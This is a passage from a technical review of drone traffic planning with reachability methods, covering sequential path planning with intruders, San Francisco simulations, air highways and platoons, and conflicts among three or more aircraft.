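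Leaving room to avoid an intruder takes a lot of space. If drones fly at up to 10 metres per second and the intruder may stay for 10 seconds, each drone could end up to 100 metres from where it began avoiding the intruder. The plan must therefore keep drones about 200 metres further apart than the danger distance. In Chen and colleagues' simulation of four drones and an intruder, the lowest-ranked drone had nearly reached its goal before the highest-ranked one left. Two drones had to abandon their planned paths, but after the intruder disappeared, both replanned and reached their goals.

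A drone that has had to avoid the intruder moves to the bottom of the ranking and replans from its new position. It first calculates the earliest time it can now reach its goal, then solves the usual problem for that arrival time. Ranking it last keeps the other drones' reservations intact, but a drone carrying blood to a hospital would lose its high rank when it was already running late.

Chen and colleagues state that the computation now grows with the square of the number of drones. This is probably because each drone has to enlarge the reservations of all higher-priority drones according to its own ability to manoeuvre. If this is done one by one, 50 drones require 1,225 enlargements and 100 drones require 4,950. This growth is still far slower than exponential, and the computer can do the work before takeoff. Replanning is more urgent because, in the worst case, a single intruder could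 force every drone to replan in the air.

*Safe and Resilient Multi-vehicle Trajectory Planning Under Adversarial Intruder* (Bansal, Chen and Tomlin, 2017) removes this worst case by limiting how many drones one intruder can disturb. The engineer first chooses the limit, $k$, according to how many drones the computers can replan in time. The method then computes a *separation region* around each drone, which contains the intruder positions that would force that drone to react. Finally, it puts a *buffer* between the separation regions of any two drones, wide enough that the intruder needs at least $T/k$ seconds to cross it, where $T$ is the longest time the intruder can stay.

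With $T = 10$ seconds and $k = 3$, crossing a buffer takes at least 3.3 seconds. The intruder could force one drone to react immediately, a second after 3.3 seconds and a third after 6.7. It couldn't reach a fourth before the tenth second, when it must leave. If a drone and the intruder can approach each other at 20 metres per second, the buffer is about 67 metres wide. Reducing $k$ to 2 would mean less replanning in flight, but it would widen the buffer to 100 metres, so fewer drones could fly at once.

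Bansal and colleagues also state that, as in the earlier method, the drones must detect the intruder before it reaches a position from which it can force a collision. This sets a minimum range for their sensors. If the intruder first appears any closer, no planning method can guarantee that a drone will escape.

*Provably Safe and Scalable Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Planning*, a later version by Bansal, Chen and colleagues, tested the buffers with 50 simulated drones, $T = 10$ seconds and $k = 3$. The intruder forced only two drones to react. The method is more cautious than necessary because it calculates the buffer as if each drone were trying to hit the intruder. The paper acknowledges that this reduces traffic density, and suggests that future work could shrink the buffers by using information about the intruder's intentions and the drones' actual plans.

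Replanning took about 9 seconds per drone on two graphics processors, or nearly half a minute for three drones. During that time the affected drones are off their plans, and the extra room around them covers only the intruder's 10-second visit. Bansal and colleagues expect more processors to cut the calculation to a fraction of a second. Otherwise the engineer would have to include the replanning time in $T$, which would make $T$ almost four times as long and require much wider spacing.

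### What a fixed order costs

Each drone gets the best route available given the drones ranked above it, but the plans as a whole may be far from the best. Chen and colleagues call the ranking "a mild structural assumption", but how mild it is depends on the traffic. Suppose a slow inspection drone wants a street for the last 60 seconds before time 0, and ten delivery drones want it for 5 seconds each, one after another, during the last 50 seconds. If the inspection drone ranks first, each delivery drone has to pass 60 seconds earlier, a total of 600 seconds. If the inspection drone ranks last, it has to pass 50 seconds earlier and the delivery drones keep their times.

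A planner could try several orders and keep the best. But each attempt requires planning again for every drone whose position in the order has changed, and 50 drones have about $3\times10^{64}$ possible orders. Even the best order may be worse than a joint plan in which two drones each give way a little, since under SPP the higher-ranked drone never gives way.

The order also determines which flights must give way to others. Bansal and colleagues' 2016 paper takes the order as given and leaves how to choose it to future work. The later version suggests first come, first served, which NASA's plans for drone traffic also mention, but its city simulation uses a random order. First come, first served is simple and requires no judgement about whose flight matters more. However, it favours operators who book early, perhaps for flights they may not make, and it puts an urgent delivery ordered a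 minute ago behind every routine flight already booked. An operator could give emergency flights a higher rank, but every drone whose reservation is in the way would then have to replan.

A drone at the bottom of the ranking may have no workable plan. Bansal and colleagues reply that it can always depart early enough to avoid those above it. This works if the operator knows about the flight well in advance. The 2014 paper is more careful, since it gives each drone an earliest possible start time and treats the task as infeasible if the drone would have to leave before then. It then assumes for simplicity that this doesn't happen. With on-demand delivery it could happen often, because a drone can't leave before its parcel is ordered.

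A later arrival time solves many of these cases, and Chen and colleagues suggest calculating the earliest feasible one when in doubt. The drone then waits on the ground until the airspace clears. A drone that has to replan in flight can't do that, and its battery limits how long it can wait in the air for a gap. It may already be in a narrow street with a higher-ranked drone coming the other way and no time to get out. A small turn by the higher-ranked drone could prevent the conflict, but the ranking doesn't allow for one.

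Every drone must also keep to its reservation. The 2014 paper assumes this. The methods for wind allow for some deviation and also let drones fly without communicating once they have the reservations. But a drone that takes off 30 seconds late or loses a motor may enter airspace reserved for another drone. The others then have to treat it as an intruder.

This makes the limit of one intruder at a time more restrictive than it appears. At the 33,000 deliveries a day estimated earlier, one stray flight in a thousand would produce 33 intruders daily. If they occur independently and each lasts 10 seconds, two would overlap about once every eight days. With one stray flight in a hundred, overlaps would happen about 13 times a day. Chen and colleagues' guarantee covers any number of intruders in succession, but not two at once, and the later version leaves simultaneous intruders to future work.

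For large areas, Bansal and colleagues propose dividing the airspace into planning regions small enough that a second intruder in the same region is unlikely, and planning each region independently. However, the safety proof covers only drones in the same priority order, so it doesn't apply to two drones on either side of a border, and a drone that crosses a border has to fit in with the reservations of the next region. Smaller regions don't help much if the drones stray for the same reason. A gust front stronger than the assumed wind limit could push dozens of them out of their reservations within the same few seconds.

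## Simulated drone traffic over San Francisco

In their 2017 case study, Chen and colleagues simulated 50 drones over San Francisco and 200 over the wider Bay Area. They examined how many drones fit over a real city and how long a computer needs to plan for them, which the safety proof for sequential path planning (SPP) does not establish.

The city case simulates 50 drones over 25 square kilometres of San Francisco. They all start from one point, and each flies to one of four destinations picked at random, which are circles 100 metres in radius. Tall buildings downtown and the city hall are obstacles. Each drone has three state variables (two for position and one for heading), a top speed of 25 metres per second and a maximum turn rate of 2 radians per second. The wind can push it in any direction at up to 6 metres per second in some runs and 11 in others. The priority order is random. In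 the regional case, 200 drones fly between Richmond, Berkeley, Oakland and San Francisco, an area of 300 square kilometres with almost no fixed obstacles, in winds of up to 11 metres per second. Both cases use robust trajectory tracking, in which each drone stays within a fixed distance of a planned path.

### How wind sets the spacing

The planned paths use only speeds of 11 to 13 metres per second and turn rates of up to 1.2 radians per second, which leaves the drone some ability to correct for wind. The resulting tracking error bound is 5 metres in the lighter wind and 35 metres in the stronger wind.

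The bound grows sevenfold while the wind limit less than doubles, probably because the stronger wind leaves the drone little spare speed. Following a plan at 13 metres per second into a 6-metre-per-second headwind takes 19 of the drone's 25 metres per second. An 11-metre-per-second headwind raises that to 24, so a drone that has fallen behind catches up at only 1 metre per second. In a steady headwind above 12 metres per second, it would keep falling further behind, and no bound would exist.

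Planning at 13 metres per second adds little flight time in the stronger wind, where the drone can count on only 14. In the lighter wind it could count on 19, so a flight takes up to 46% longer than necessary.

Chen and colleagues set the minimum separation between drones at 10 metres. Since two drones may each stray towards the other, their planned positions must stay at least $10 + 2\times5 = 20$ metres apart in the lighter wind and $10 + 2\times35 = 80$ metres in the stronger.

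Chen and colleagues checked the separation by plotting the distance from the drone ranked 17th to its nearest neighbour in still air, a steady west wind, random wind and the worst-case wind. The distance never fell below 10 metres, but this check covers only 49 of the 1,225 pairs of drones. The plot of all the traffic used random wind, drawn separately for each drone at every time step, and such gusts mostly cancel out. Real wind pushes neighbouring drones the same way for minutes at a time. For most pairs, the simulation therefore adds little evidence of safe separation beyond the proof.

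### When lanes form

The simulated drones formed traffic lanes that nobody had programmed. When all the drones are due at the same time, a lower-ranked drone can't wait for higher-ranked ones, so it takes a curved path beside the direct one. When arrival times are further apart, it can take the direct path a little later. The table compares the five city runs with the distance a drone covers between consecutive scheduled arrivals.

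| Wind limit (m/s) | Time between arrivals (s) | Distance covered (m) | Spacing needed (m) | Result for each destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 20 | Several lanes |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 80 | Several lanes, further apart |
| 6 | 5 | 55–65 | 20 | One lane |
| 11 | 5 | 55–65 | 80 | Several lanes, but fewer than with no gap |
| 11 | 10 | 110–130 | 80 | One lane |

A single lane appears exactly where the distance covered exceeds the spacing needed. (Consecutive drones share a destination only about a quarter of the time, but those pairs are the ones that need the room.)

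The match supports the 10-metre separation, which is otherwise in some doubt. In a later version of the same simulations, Bansal and colleagues report a smallest gap of just over 100 metres in a snapshot near one destination, and they use a collision radius of 100 metres in their intruder test. But a separation of 100 metres would require planned points to be 110 or 170 metres apart, and neither of the single-lane results would be easy to explain.

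### What the spacing means for capacity

This uncertainty matters because capacity depends heavily on the separation between drones. The figures below assume a planned speed of 12 metres per second, and the last column also assumes that the drones are spread over a square grid. All the figures are upper limits because they ignore buildings, turns and crossings.

| Separation (m) | Wind limit (m/s) | Spacing (m) | Drones per hour in one lane | Drones per square kilometre |
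|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 20 | 2,160 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 11 | 80 | 540 | 156 |
| 100 | 6 | 110 | 393 | 83 |
| 100 | 11 | 170 | 254 | 35 |

With the 10-metre separation, the stronger wind cuts the flow in a lane to a quarter and the density to a sixteenth. An operator who filled the schedule for a moderate breeze would have four times as many flights per lane as a strong wind allows, and would have to cancel or delay most of them if the forecast changed.

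Straight lanes could still carry a lot of traffic. The 33,000 deliveries a day estimated earlier come to 2,750 an hour over a 12-hour day. If every drone flew in the same direction, that would fill two lanes in the lighter wind or six in the stronger wind.

Crossings reduce the number of drones a lane can carry. If two drones fly at the same speed $v$ on paths that cross at right angles, and one reaches the crossing $\tau$ seconds after the other, the closest they come is $v\tau/\sqrt2$. For a drone to pass safely midway between two others on the crossing lane, those two must therefore be $2\sqrt2$ times the normal spacing apart, or 226 metres in the stronger wind. Each lane then carries about 190 drones an hour instead of 540.

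In the regional case, the routes between Richmond and Oakland cross those between Berkeley and San Francisco near the centre. A drone was due every 5 seconds, or 720 an hour, spread over 12 origin-destination pairs. That averages 60 an hour on each route, about a third of the limit for a single crossing. The plans kept the drones apart where the routes cross, but the run didn't test how well the method works near saturation.

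The size of the destinations is another constraint. With a 35-metre bound, the planner has to shrink each destination circle from a radius of 100 metres to 65, which leaves room for only four planned points 80 metres apart. On average, 12 or 13 drones share each destination, so when all are due at once, most have to arrive early and make room for the others. The simulation doesn't include landing pads or the time a drone spends on one.

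### Planning time and on-demand flights

Planning a path in the city took an average of 2 seconds per drone on a desktop computer with two graphics processors, so planning for all 50 drones took under two minutes. Without the graphics processors, it took 33 seconds per drone in C++ (27 minutes in total) and 200 seconds per drone in Matlab (2.8 hours in total).

In the regional case, planning each drone's route took about 4 minutes even on the graphics processors, because the planner needed a finer grid over a much larger area. Planning 200 drones one after another would take $200\times4 = 800$ minutes, or about 13.3 hours, while their scheduled arrivals span less than 17 minutes. Bansal and colleagues estimate that the same computation would take about 10 days in C++ and 90 days in Matlab, although the speed ratios from the city case give about 9 and 56 days.

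A new delivery drone can be added without repeating the 13-hour computation. If it ranks last, all the existing plans stand and the computer solves one more problem, which takes 2 seconds in the city or 4 minutes in the region. A 4-minute wait may be acceptable while someone packs the parcel, but the regional planner can handle only 15 flights an hour and the simulated traffic had 720, so a queue would build up. Because each plan depends on the ones ranked above it, extra computers would have to share the work on a single drone's grid, or plan at the same time only for drones that can't meet.

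The city planner comes much closer to the estimated demand of 2,750 flights an hour, with 1,800. But leaving room for an intruder takes 9 seconds per drone, which lowers the rate to 400 flights an hour. Changing the assumed wind limit is worse still, because it alters every reservation and the whole sequence has to start again.

These timings come from old hardware, and solvers have improved since. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solve the two-aircraft game in 9 milliseconds with 51 grid points per variable, and in about a tenth of a second with 101. They also simulated six quadcopters fighting three fires over an area 20 kilometres square. The background wind blew at 12 metres per second and slowly changed direction, and a moving vortex added gusts of up to 30 metres per second, faster than the drones' speed of 20. The program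 recalculated ten times a second which drone could reach each point first, given the wind and the drones' current positions. Each update took 4 milliseconds, and the drones put out all the fires.

This removes the need to plan offline, but the problem is easier because the program decides which drone to send and doesn't keep the drones apart. It also assumes that the wind is known and that a drone can turn instantly. Its grid cells are 100 metres wide, too coarse for planned paths 20 or even 80 metres apart. Weekly and Bayen's computing speeds make it plausible that SPP would run much faster today, but they aren't enough to work out a new time for the 200 drones.

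### What the model leaves out

The simulated drones in the San Francisco study are more agile than real ones. At 25 metres per second, a turn rate of 2 radians per second means a sideways acceleration of 50 metres per second squared, about five times gravity. Even the gentler planned paths allow 15.6 metres per second squared, which would require a quadrotor to tilt by 58 degrees. The model also lets a drone change speed instantly. Real drones would probably stray further than 5 or 35 metres under the same planning limits, so they would need wider spacing or slower, smoother plans.

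All the simulated drones are identical, though Chen and colleagues note that the method also works for a mixture. A drone with a 5-metre bound and one with a 35-metre bound would need 50 metres between their planned points. The simulations leave out navigation errors and communication faults. If each drone's position estimate could be off by 3 metres, the spacing would have to grow by at least 6 metres, a 30% increase in the lighter wind. Communication faults would matter mainly when an operator had to send out new plans.

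The study also keeps every drone at one height. The band from 200 to 500 feet is about 91 metres deep, enough for five layers 20 metres apart or two layers 80 metres apart, if drones hold their height only as accurately as their horizontal position. *Real-time Traffic Simulation and Management for Large-scale Urban Air Mobility* (2024) compares aircraft at a single height of 500 metres with aircraft in bands 100 and 200 metres deep. Traffic flow peaked at markedly different numbers of aircraft in the flat and three-dimensional cases. As demand rose, a few aircraft could get stuck almost hovering where corridors met, and the congestion then spread. SPP avoids such jams as long as every drone keeps to its reservation.

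Other simulations leave decisions about separation until the aircraft are in flight. In *Separation Assurance in Urban Air Mobility Systems using Shared Scheduling Protocols* (2025), aircraft on different routes take off at the same time with no advance planning to separate them, and use a shared protocol to agree on the order in which to cross each intersection. With 5 to 25 aircraft per route, every version of the protocol cut the number of times aircraft came within 150 metres of each other to zero. However, the aircraft had to wait in the air, for longer as traffic grew, whereas an SPP drone can wait on the ground. The test assumed that aircraft on the same route could keep their distance by adjusting their speed.

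*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) also simulates air taxis over the Bay Area, but without reservations. Each air taxi detects other aircraft within 5 kilometres and follows a policy trained by reinforcement learning, while a filter based on a control barrier-value function corrects its commands to avoid the most urgent neighbour. The filter guarantees safety for only one pair of aircraft at a time, so the training also penalises aircraft for closing in on several neighbours at once. The table gives averages over 25 simulated runs, where a near-collision means two aircraft coming within 1,500 feet of each other.

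| Training | 8 aircraft merging: travel time | Near-collisions | 16 aircraft crossing: travel time | Near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Filter only | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

The full method cut travel time by a third in both scenarios compared with training without either of its parts. Its effect on safety was less consistent. It more than halved near-collisions in the merging traffic, but at the crossing its advantage over the policy trained with no safety measures was too small to mean much in 25 runs. If the percentages count each aircraft at each second, 0.056% is about a third of a second per flight on average. Choi and colleagues present the scenarios as emergencies in which central traffic control has failed. The comparison includes only learned policies,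 so it can't show whether advance reservations would have been faster or safer for the same traffic.

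## Air highways and platoons

In the San Francisco simulations, drones formed lanes that nobody had designed. Chen and colleagues proposed in 2016 to lay out lanes in advance, which they call *air highways*, and make drones fly along them in single-file *platoons*. They want to restrict what each aircraft may do so that nearly every conflict involves only two aircraft, because a reachability computation can handle two aircraft but not fifty. They support the proposal with a proof about pairs of aircraft, simulations with up to seven aircraft and a small laboratory demonstration.

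### Placing the highways

An air highway is a straight line at a fixed height, with one speed and one direction of travel. A drone's route is a chain of highways joined at *waypoints*. Highway placement starts from a *cost map*, which gives the cost $c(p)$ of each metre flown over the point $p$. A regulator could set the cost to reflect noise, danger to people below or interference with airliners.

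Searching directly for the best chain is hard because the number of waypoints and all their positions can vary. The researchers therefore find the cheapest path of any shape and straighten it afterwards. Let $V(p)$ be the lowest total cost of flying from the origin $p_o$ to $p$. (Here $V$ is a cost and not a safety margin.) Flying one metre in the direction in which $V$ rises fastest adds $c(p)$ to the total, so

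$$|\nabla V(p)| = c(p), \qquad V(p_o) = 0.$$

This is the *Eikonal equation*, which also describes how a wave spreads when its speed varies with location. Chen and colleagues print it as $c\,|\nabla V| = 1$, which is correct if $c$ is the wave's speed, the reciprocal of the cost. If $c$ is the cost, the printed form would make airports the lowest-cost places to fly over. Their plotted contours of $V$ are far apart where the cost is low, as $|\nabla V| = c$ requires, so the error seems to be only in the printed formula.

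The *fast marching method* solves the equation by working outwards from the origin. At each step it takes the grid point with the lowest provisional cost and makes that cost final. Every extra metre adds to the cost, so a route through a point finalised later cannot lower it. The computer therefore never revisits a finished point, and it computes the whole map in about a second. Following $V$ downhill from any destination to the origin then gives the lowest-cost path between them.

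For the San Francisco Bay Area, the researchers set the cost at 4 around airports, 1 over cities, 1/4 over other land and 1/16 over water. A kilometre over a city therefore adds as much to a path's cost as 16 kilometres over water. The paths they computed from Concord to several other cities mostly ran together and separated only near their destinations.

These shared trunk routes emerge because cost varies across the map. If two lowest-cost paths from Concord pass through the same point, they share the whole route up to it, because the lowest-cost route to that point is best for both. If cost were the same everywhere, the paths would be straight lines that meet only at Concord. Low-cost areas, and the edges of high-cost ones, make the paths converge.

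The same differences in cost can make flights much longer. Suppose the direct route to a destination crosses 10 kilometres of city and costs 10. A 30-kilometre detour with 28 kilometres over water costs $2 + 28/16 = 3.75$, so the method would choose the detour. Adding 1 per kilometre to the cost for time and battery use would reverse the choice, since the direct route would then cost 20 and the detour 33.75.

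The computer turns a path into highways by tracing it back from the destination and marking a waypoint wherever the heading has changed by more than a set angle. It then merges waypoints that are close together. Straightening the path can move the route over ground that the original avoided, so an engineer should check the cost again. The calculation is quick enough that an operator could repeat it whenever an accident closes part of the airspace. The researchers do not specify when highways should move, and drones already flying on one would need time to leave it.

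A one-second calculation is realistic for a regional map with one origin, but *Air corridor planning for urban drone delivery* (2025) reports that planning a city-wide network of separated corridors requires much finer resolution in space and time, which makes the computation difficult. Corridors also need continuous radio coverage, so *Co-planning of Flight Corridors and Communication Infrastructure for Urban Drone Logistics Networks* (2026) chooses routes and radio base stations together. A cost map could exclude areas without coverage, but it couldn't be used to choose where to build a new base station.

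### The four modes of a platoon aircraft

Chen and colleagues model each aircraft as a *hybrid system*, which switches between a few modes, each with its own rules. A *Free* aircraft is not on a highway. A *Leader* flies at the highway's speed at the front of a platoon, possibly alone. A *Follower* keeps a fixed distance behind the aircraft in front. A *Faulty* aircraft can no longer follow the rules, perhaps because of a malfunction, and must leave the highway's altitude range within a set time.

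The modeled aircraft is a quadrotor that flies at constant height and can accelerate in two horizontal directions. Its state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity. The table shows which reachable set provides the control that completes each change of mode.

| Change | Set that provides the control |
|---|---|
| Free to Leader, by entering a highway | States from which the aircraft can reach the entry point at the highway's velocity |
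| Leader or Follower to Leader on another highway | The same kind of set, for a point on the new highway |
| Follower to Leader, by splitting a platoon | The same kind of set, for a point on the current highway |
| Free or Leader to Follower, by joining a platoon | States relative to the platoon's leader from which the aircraft can reach its place at the leader's velocity |
| Follower to Follower in another platoon | The same kind of relative set, for the new leader |
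| Leader or Follower to Free | None given |
| Any mode to Faulty | None, since the descent is an assumption |

During all these changes, the control that prevents collisions comes from one other set, the unsafe set of a two-aircraft game with six variables: relative position, relative velocity and the avoiding aircraft's own velocity. The failure set contains states in which the aircraft are too close in both horizontal directions, or in which the avoiding aircraft exceeds its speed limit. The other aircraft's acceleration is the disturbance. As in a least-restrictive filter, the avoiding aircraft changes its command only at the edge of the unsafe set.

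The two horizontal directions don't affect each other in this model, so the computation splits as described earlier, and the solver needs grids with two and three variables instead of four and six. The guarantees claimed in the abstract cover "all mode transitions", but the paper gives no controller for leaving a highway.

### One aircraft joins a platoon

In one simulation, five Free aircraft form a platoon on an empty highway with a speed of 10 metres per second. The first enters the highway and becomes the Leader. The second aims for a place behind the Leader that moves with it.

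While Free, the second aircraft checks its state against the unsafe set for each of the other four. If it is outside all four sets, it flies straight towards its place until it enters the relative reach set. It then applies the best control from that set until it reaches the Leader's velocity. In the simulation, the aircraft was using this control 8 seconds after the start.

It is now a Follower, and a simple feedback rule keeps it in position:

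$$u_i = k_p\,(p_1 + r_i - p_i) + k_v\,(v_1 - v_i) + u_1.$$

Here $p$, $v$ and $u$ are position, velocity and acceleration, the subscript 1 stands for the Leader, and $r_i$ is the Follower's assigned place relative to it. The first term corrects position errors, the second corrects velocity errors, and the third copies the Leader's acceleration. Copying it requires the Leader to transmit its commands, and the researchers assume perfect communication. While no outsider is nearby, the Follower now checks for collisions only with the aircraft directly in front and behind. By 20.9 seconds, all five aircraft were flying in one platoon.

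The guarantee that an aircraft will reach its place is weaker than the guarantee against collisions. No proof covers the straight flight at the start, although it worked consistently in the simulations. The relative reach set assumes that the Leader keeps a constant velocity. The reaching and avoiding sets are also computed separately, so a turn to avoid a collision may take the aircraft out of the reach set and delay its arrival indefinitely. In sequential path planning, by contrast, a single reach-avoid set covers both arrival and safety.

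### What the collision guarantee covers

A *safety breach* occurs when one aircraft behaves unexpectedly and a second aircraft reaches the edge of its unsafe set relative to the first. The safety guarantee applies within one altitude range and only if each aircraft has at most one breach.

Suppose the third aircraft in a platoon malfunctions. In single file, it mainly threatens the second and the fourth. The fourth is still outside its unsafe set when the breach begins, so it has a control that avoids the third for the whole time horizon, whatever the third does. The engineer sets this horizon to the time a Faulty aircraft needs to leave the altitude range, so the third has left by the time the guarantee ends.

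The time limit is essential because only the avoiding aircraft has a speed limit in the model, so a hostile aircraft with unlimited time could eventually catch it. An earlier version, *Safe Platooning of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles via Reachability* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2015), assumes that a Faulty aircraft leaves the altitude range within 1.5 seconds. A drone whose motors stop falls about 11 metres in that time, so the range can't be much deeper than that. A drone whose fault leaves it hovering would break the assumption. For aircraft outside the platoon, the paper uses a 3-second horizon, but an intruder may stay longer.

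The proof also assumes that a Faulty aircraft can't accelerate or brake harder than a healthy one. Suppose a Faulty aircraft hits a cable at 10 metres per second and stops dead. A Follower flying at the same speed that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, so platoon members flying closer together than that could collide even if the Follower did everything right. The model also leaves out wind, so gusts would need an extra allowance.

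If two breaches occur at once, a drone turning away from one aircraft may enter the path of the other. Chen and colleagues propose that aircraft causing extra breaches move to another altitude. Each additional altitude range would remove one breach, so $K$ simultaneous breaches would need $K-1$ additional ranges. They leave the details to future work. One remaining problem is that a drone dropping from the highest range may pass through other highways.

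They also state that all the aircraft are safe as long as there are no more breaches than affected aircraft. This condition is too weak, because a different healthy aircraft has to resolve each breach. Suppose one healthy aircraft must avoid two Faulty ones, while two other healthy aircraft must avoid each other. There are three breaches and three healthy aircraft, but the first aircraft still has to avoid two threats with one control.

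### The other simulations and the laboratory test

In the second of the three 2016 simulations, an intruder flew across the path of a four-aircraft platoon. The Leader reached the edge of its unsafe set at 11.9 seconds and steered slightly off the highway. Two seconds later all four aircraft had spread out to let the intruder through, and by 19.9 seconds they were back in line. The intruder flew straight, but the unsafe sets accounted for any manoeuvre it could have made.

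In the third simulation, platoons of three and four aircraft flew on crossing highways. The Leader of the larger platoon joined the smaller one as a Follower, and the aircraft behind it took over as Leader. One of the two remaining Followers then changed platoons too, and the other moved up to fill the gap. About 15 seconds after the start of the sequence, the platoons had two and five members.

The 2015 paper includes a more demanding case, with a minimum separation of 2 metres and a speed limit of 5 metres per second. The middle aircraft of five malfunctions and flies backwards along the highway. The fourth aircraft begins avoiding it after 1 second, and the fifth follows the fourth. By 4.5 seconds the fourth is rejoining the highway. The front two aircraft don't need to react, and none of the aircraft has to change altitude.

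Chen and colleagues conclude from their simulations that single-file platoons make multiple breaches unlikely. Estimating the probability would take many runs with intruders arriving from random directions, including some flying along the platoon instead of across it. The simulations also leave out wind, position errors and communication delays, all of which matter more when aircraft fly close together.

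*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* mentions that researchers at Berkeley implemented platooning on Crazyflie 2.0 quadrotors, but it doesn't give the number of aircraft or any measurements. The demonstration suggests that the controllers can run on real aircraft, but it provides little evidence of how reliably they prevent collisions.

### Structured or free flight

How much highways lengthen each flight depends on their layout. On a square grid like city streets, a trip would be 27% longer than a straight line on average, and 41% longer in the worst direction. Free flight avoids this extra distance when there are few drones, but as traffic grows, drones have to fly around one another. *Network Traffic Dynamics in Urban Low-Altitude Air Transport* (2026) measures these detours by dividing the average trip length by the average shortest distance, and finds that congestion reduces the share of the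 drones' movement that brings them closer to their destinations. Judged by distance alone, free flight would lose its advantage over the square grid once detours added more than 27% to the average trip.

Highways should also make traffic easier for people to monitor. A controller could watch 100 platoons on known routes more easily than 700 drones flying in all directions. This is plausible, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it with human controllers.

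They suggest that free flight may be safe enough in a neighbourhood while a city may need highways, but they leave the density at which highways become necessary to further research. For a rough estimate of how often conflicts would occur, suppose 700 drones fly at one height over 300 square kilometres, at 12 metres per second in random directions, and must stay 80 metres apart. Each comes into conflict with another about every three minutes, or about ten times in a half-hour flight. If resolving a conflict takes 10 seconds, there is about an 11% chance that a third drone comes into conflict with one of the pair during that time, so an average flight includes about one three-way conflict.

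With 70 drones, each flight would have about one conflict, and only about 1% of flights would have a three-way conflict. A tenth of the traffic produces a hundredth as many three-way conflicts per flight. Real routes aren't random and drones can fly at several heights, so these figures don't establish the threshold. But they suggest that pairwise avoidance can work well in a trial with a few dozen drones and still fail at the traffic levels companies hope for.

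The debate over free flight is older than these proposals. *A Simulation Framework for Fast Design Space Exploration* (2019) described whether free flight can safely carry very dense traffic as an open question for both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. *PB-STDG* (2026), which proposes a guidance method for drone roads, reports that most drones still fly freely in practice.

Studies disagree about whether free flight is safer than structured airspace. *Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2025), a survey, rates free airspace very high for capacity but low for safety, while simulations that compare the two have generally found a lower risk of collision in free flight. Both findings could be right, because free flight spreads drones over more space, which makes encounters rarer but harder to predict. *Congestion-Aware Path Re-routing Strategy for Dense Urban Airspace* (2024) warns of domino effects,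 in which avoiding one drone creates a conflict with the next.

*Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks* (2026) argues that corridors simplify planning for the whole network but move the difficulty to the places where aircraft merge. Simulated drones following one-way streets had so many conflicts when turning and merging that the layout lost much of its benefit.

The way aircraft keep their distance inside a corridor also matters. *From Visual to Digital* (Fujita, Pruekprasert et al., 2026) compares two spacing rules in a simulated corridor 3 kilometres long, with an average speed of 20 metres per second. Under the local rule, each aircraft watched the one ahead and aimed for a gap of 20 or 67 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.9 seconds. Under the scheduled rule, aircraft shared their arrival times at waypoints and kept them 2 seconds apart, or 1 second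 when necessary. In some runs, a 50-metre stretch closed repeatedly for 10 seconds at a time. The simulations tested traffic of up to 900 aircraft an hour.

| Rule | No closures | Every 100 s, 25 s warning | Every 40 s, 25 s warning | Every 40 s, 15 s warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, 20 m | Kept up with demand | Collisions at several rates above 400 an hour | Collisions at most rates | Collisions above about 250 an hour |
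| Local, 67 m | Levelled off near 680 an hour | No collisions | No collisions, but congested | A collision at about 400 an hour |
| Scheduled, 3 s update delay | Kept up with demand | No collisions | Collisions at high rates | Collisions at high rates |
| Scheduled, 0.2 s update delay | Kept up with demand | No collisions | No collisions | Collisions at high rates |

The limit of 680 follows from the spacing. At 20 metres per second, the longer gap is $67 + 1.9\times20 = 105$ metres, so one aircraft can pass every 5.25 seconds. This limit is about a quarter below the highest flow tested. Under the longer local gap, the collision occurred at an intermediate rate but not at higher ones, which suggests that the results depend partly on how arrivals happened to coincide with closures.

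Fujita and colleagues' aircraft could only speed up or slow down, while a drone in free flight could go around an obstruction. *Developing Fundamental Diagrams for Urban Air Mobility Traffic Based on Physical Experiments* (2025) compares similar choices in simulations and with real drones. Drones that circled around a conflict had a higher maximum flow than drones that stopped and gave way, probably because they kept moving and didn't block others. Wider safety spacing reduced the maximum flow.

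Much larger simulations support careful scheduling inside corridors. SESAR 3 JU's *Engage 2 Catalyst Fund Project Final Technical Report* (2026), from the European air traffic research partnership, describes looping corridors for 10,000 drones. Its method chooses each drone's layer, entry time and speed, and reportedly eliminates all conflicts. This is evidence that a computer can find a conflict-free schedule at that scale, but it does not show that the traffic would stay safe if drones missed their entry times.

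Research on passenger and heavy-freight corridors has similar gaps. In *Corridor Design and Separation Definition in Advanced Air Mobility*, Vinogradov, Mishra and colleagues (2026) screened 2,039 papers published up to June 2024 and kept 62. They found no integrated approach to corridor design, and only about a quarter of the papers examined how far apart aircraft should be. Many relied on separation standards written for conventional aviation. The review excludes small drones because their operating and safety requirements differ, so its findings don't directly apply to delivery drones.

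## Conflicts among three or more aircraft

Reservations and air highways reduce the chance that a drone has to avoid more than one other at a time. But where traffic merges or drones fly freely, a third aircraft can still join a conflict between two. A grid computation with three relative variables can prove that one aircraft can avoid another. For three aircraft in level flight at fixed speeds, the computation needs six, and combining the answers for each pair doesn't give the answer for all three. Researchers have proved a guarantee for three aircraft that cooperate. For larger groups, most of the evidence comes from simulations and laboratory flights with up to eight small drones.

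### Safe from each of two drones, but not from both

Suppose a drone flies straight ahead at 10 metres per second. It can't slow down, but it can accelerate sideways at up to 4 metres per second squared. Two cargo drones fly towards it side by side, also at 10 metres per second, and neither changes course. One is 6 metres to the left of the first drone's line and the other is 6 metres to the right. All drones must stay at least 10 metres apart. The cargo drones are 12 metres from each other, so they meet this requirement as a pair.

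When the cargo drones are 40 metres ahead, the first drone will pass them in two seconds. In that time it can move at most $\tfrac12 \times 4 \times 2^2 = 8$ metres sideways. If only one cargo drone were there, the first drone could stay at least 13 metres away from it by swerving left to avoid the right-hand one or right to avoid the left-hand one. The state is therefore safe in each pairwise calculation, with 3 metres to spare.

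With both cargo drones there, the first drone would have to move at least 16 metres to one side before passing them, which is twice as far as it can get. The best it can do is fly straight between them, 6 metres from each, which is 4 metres too close.

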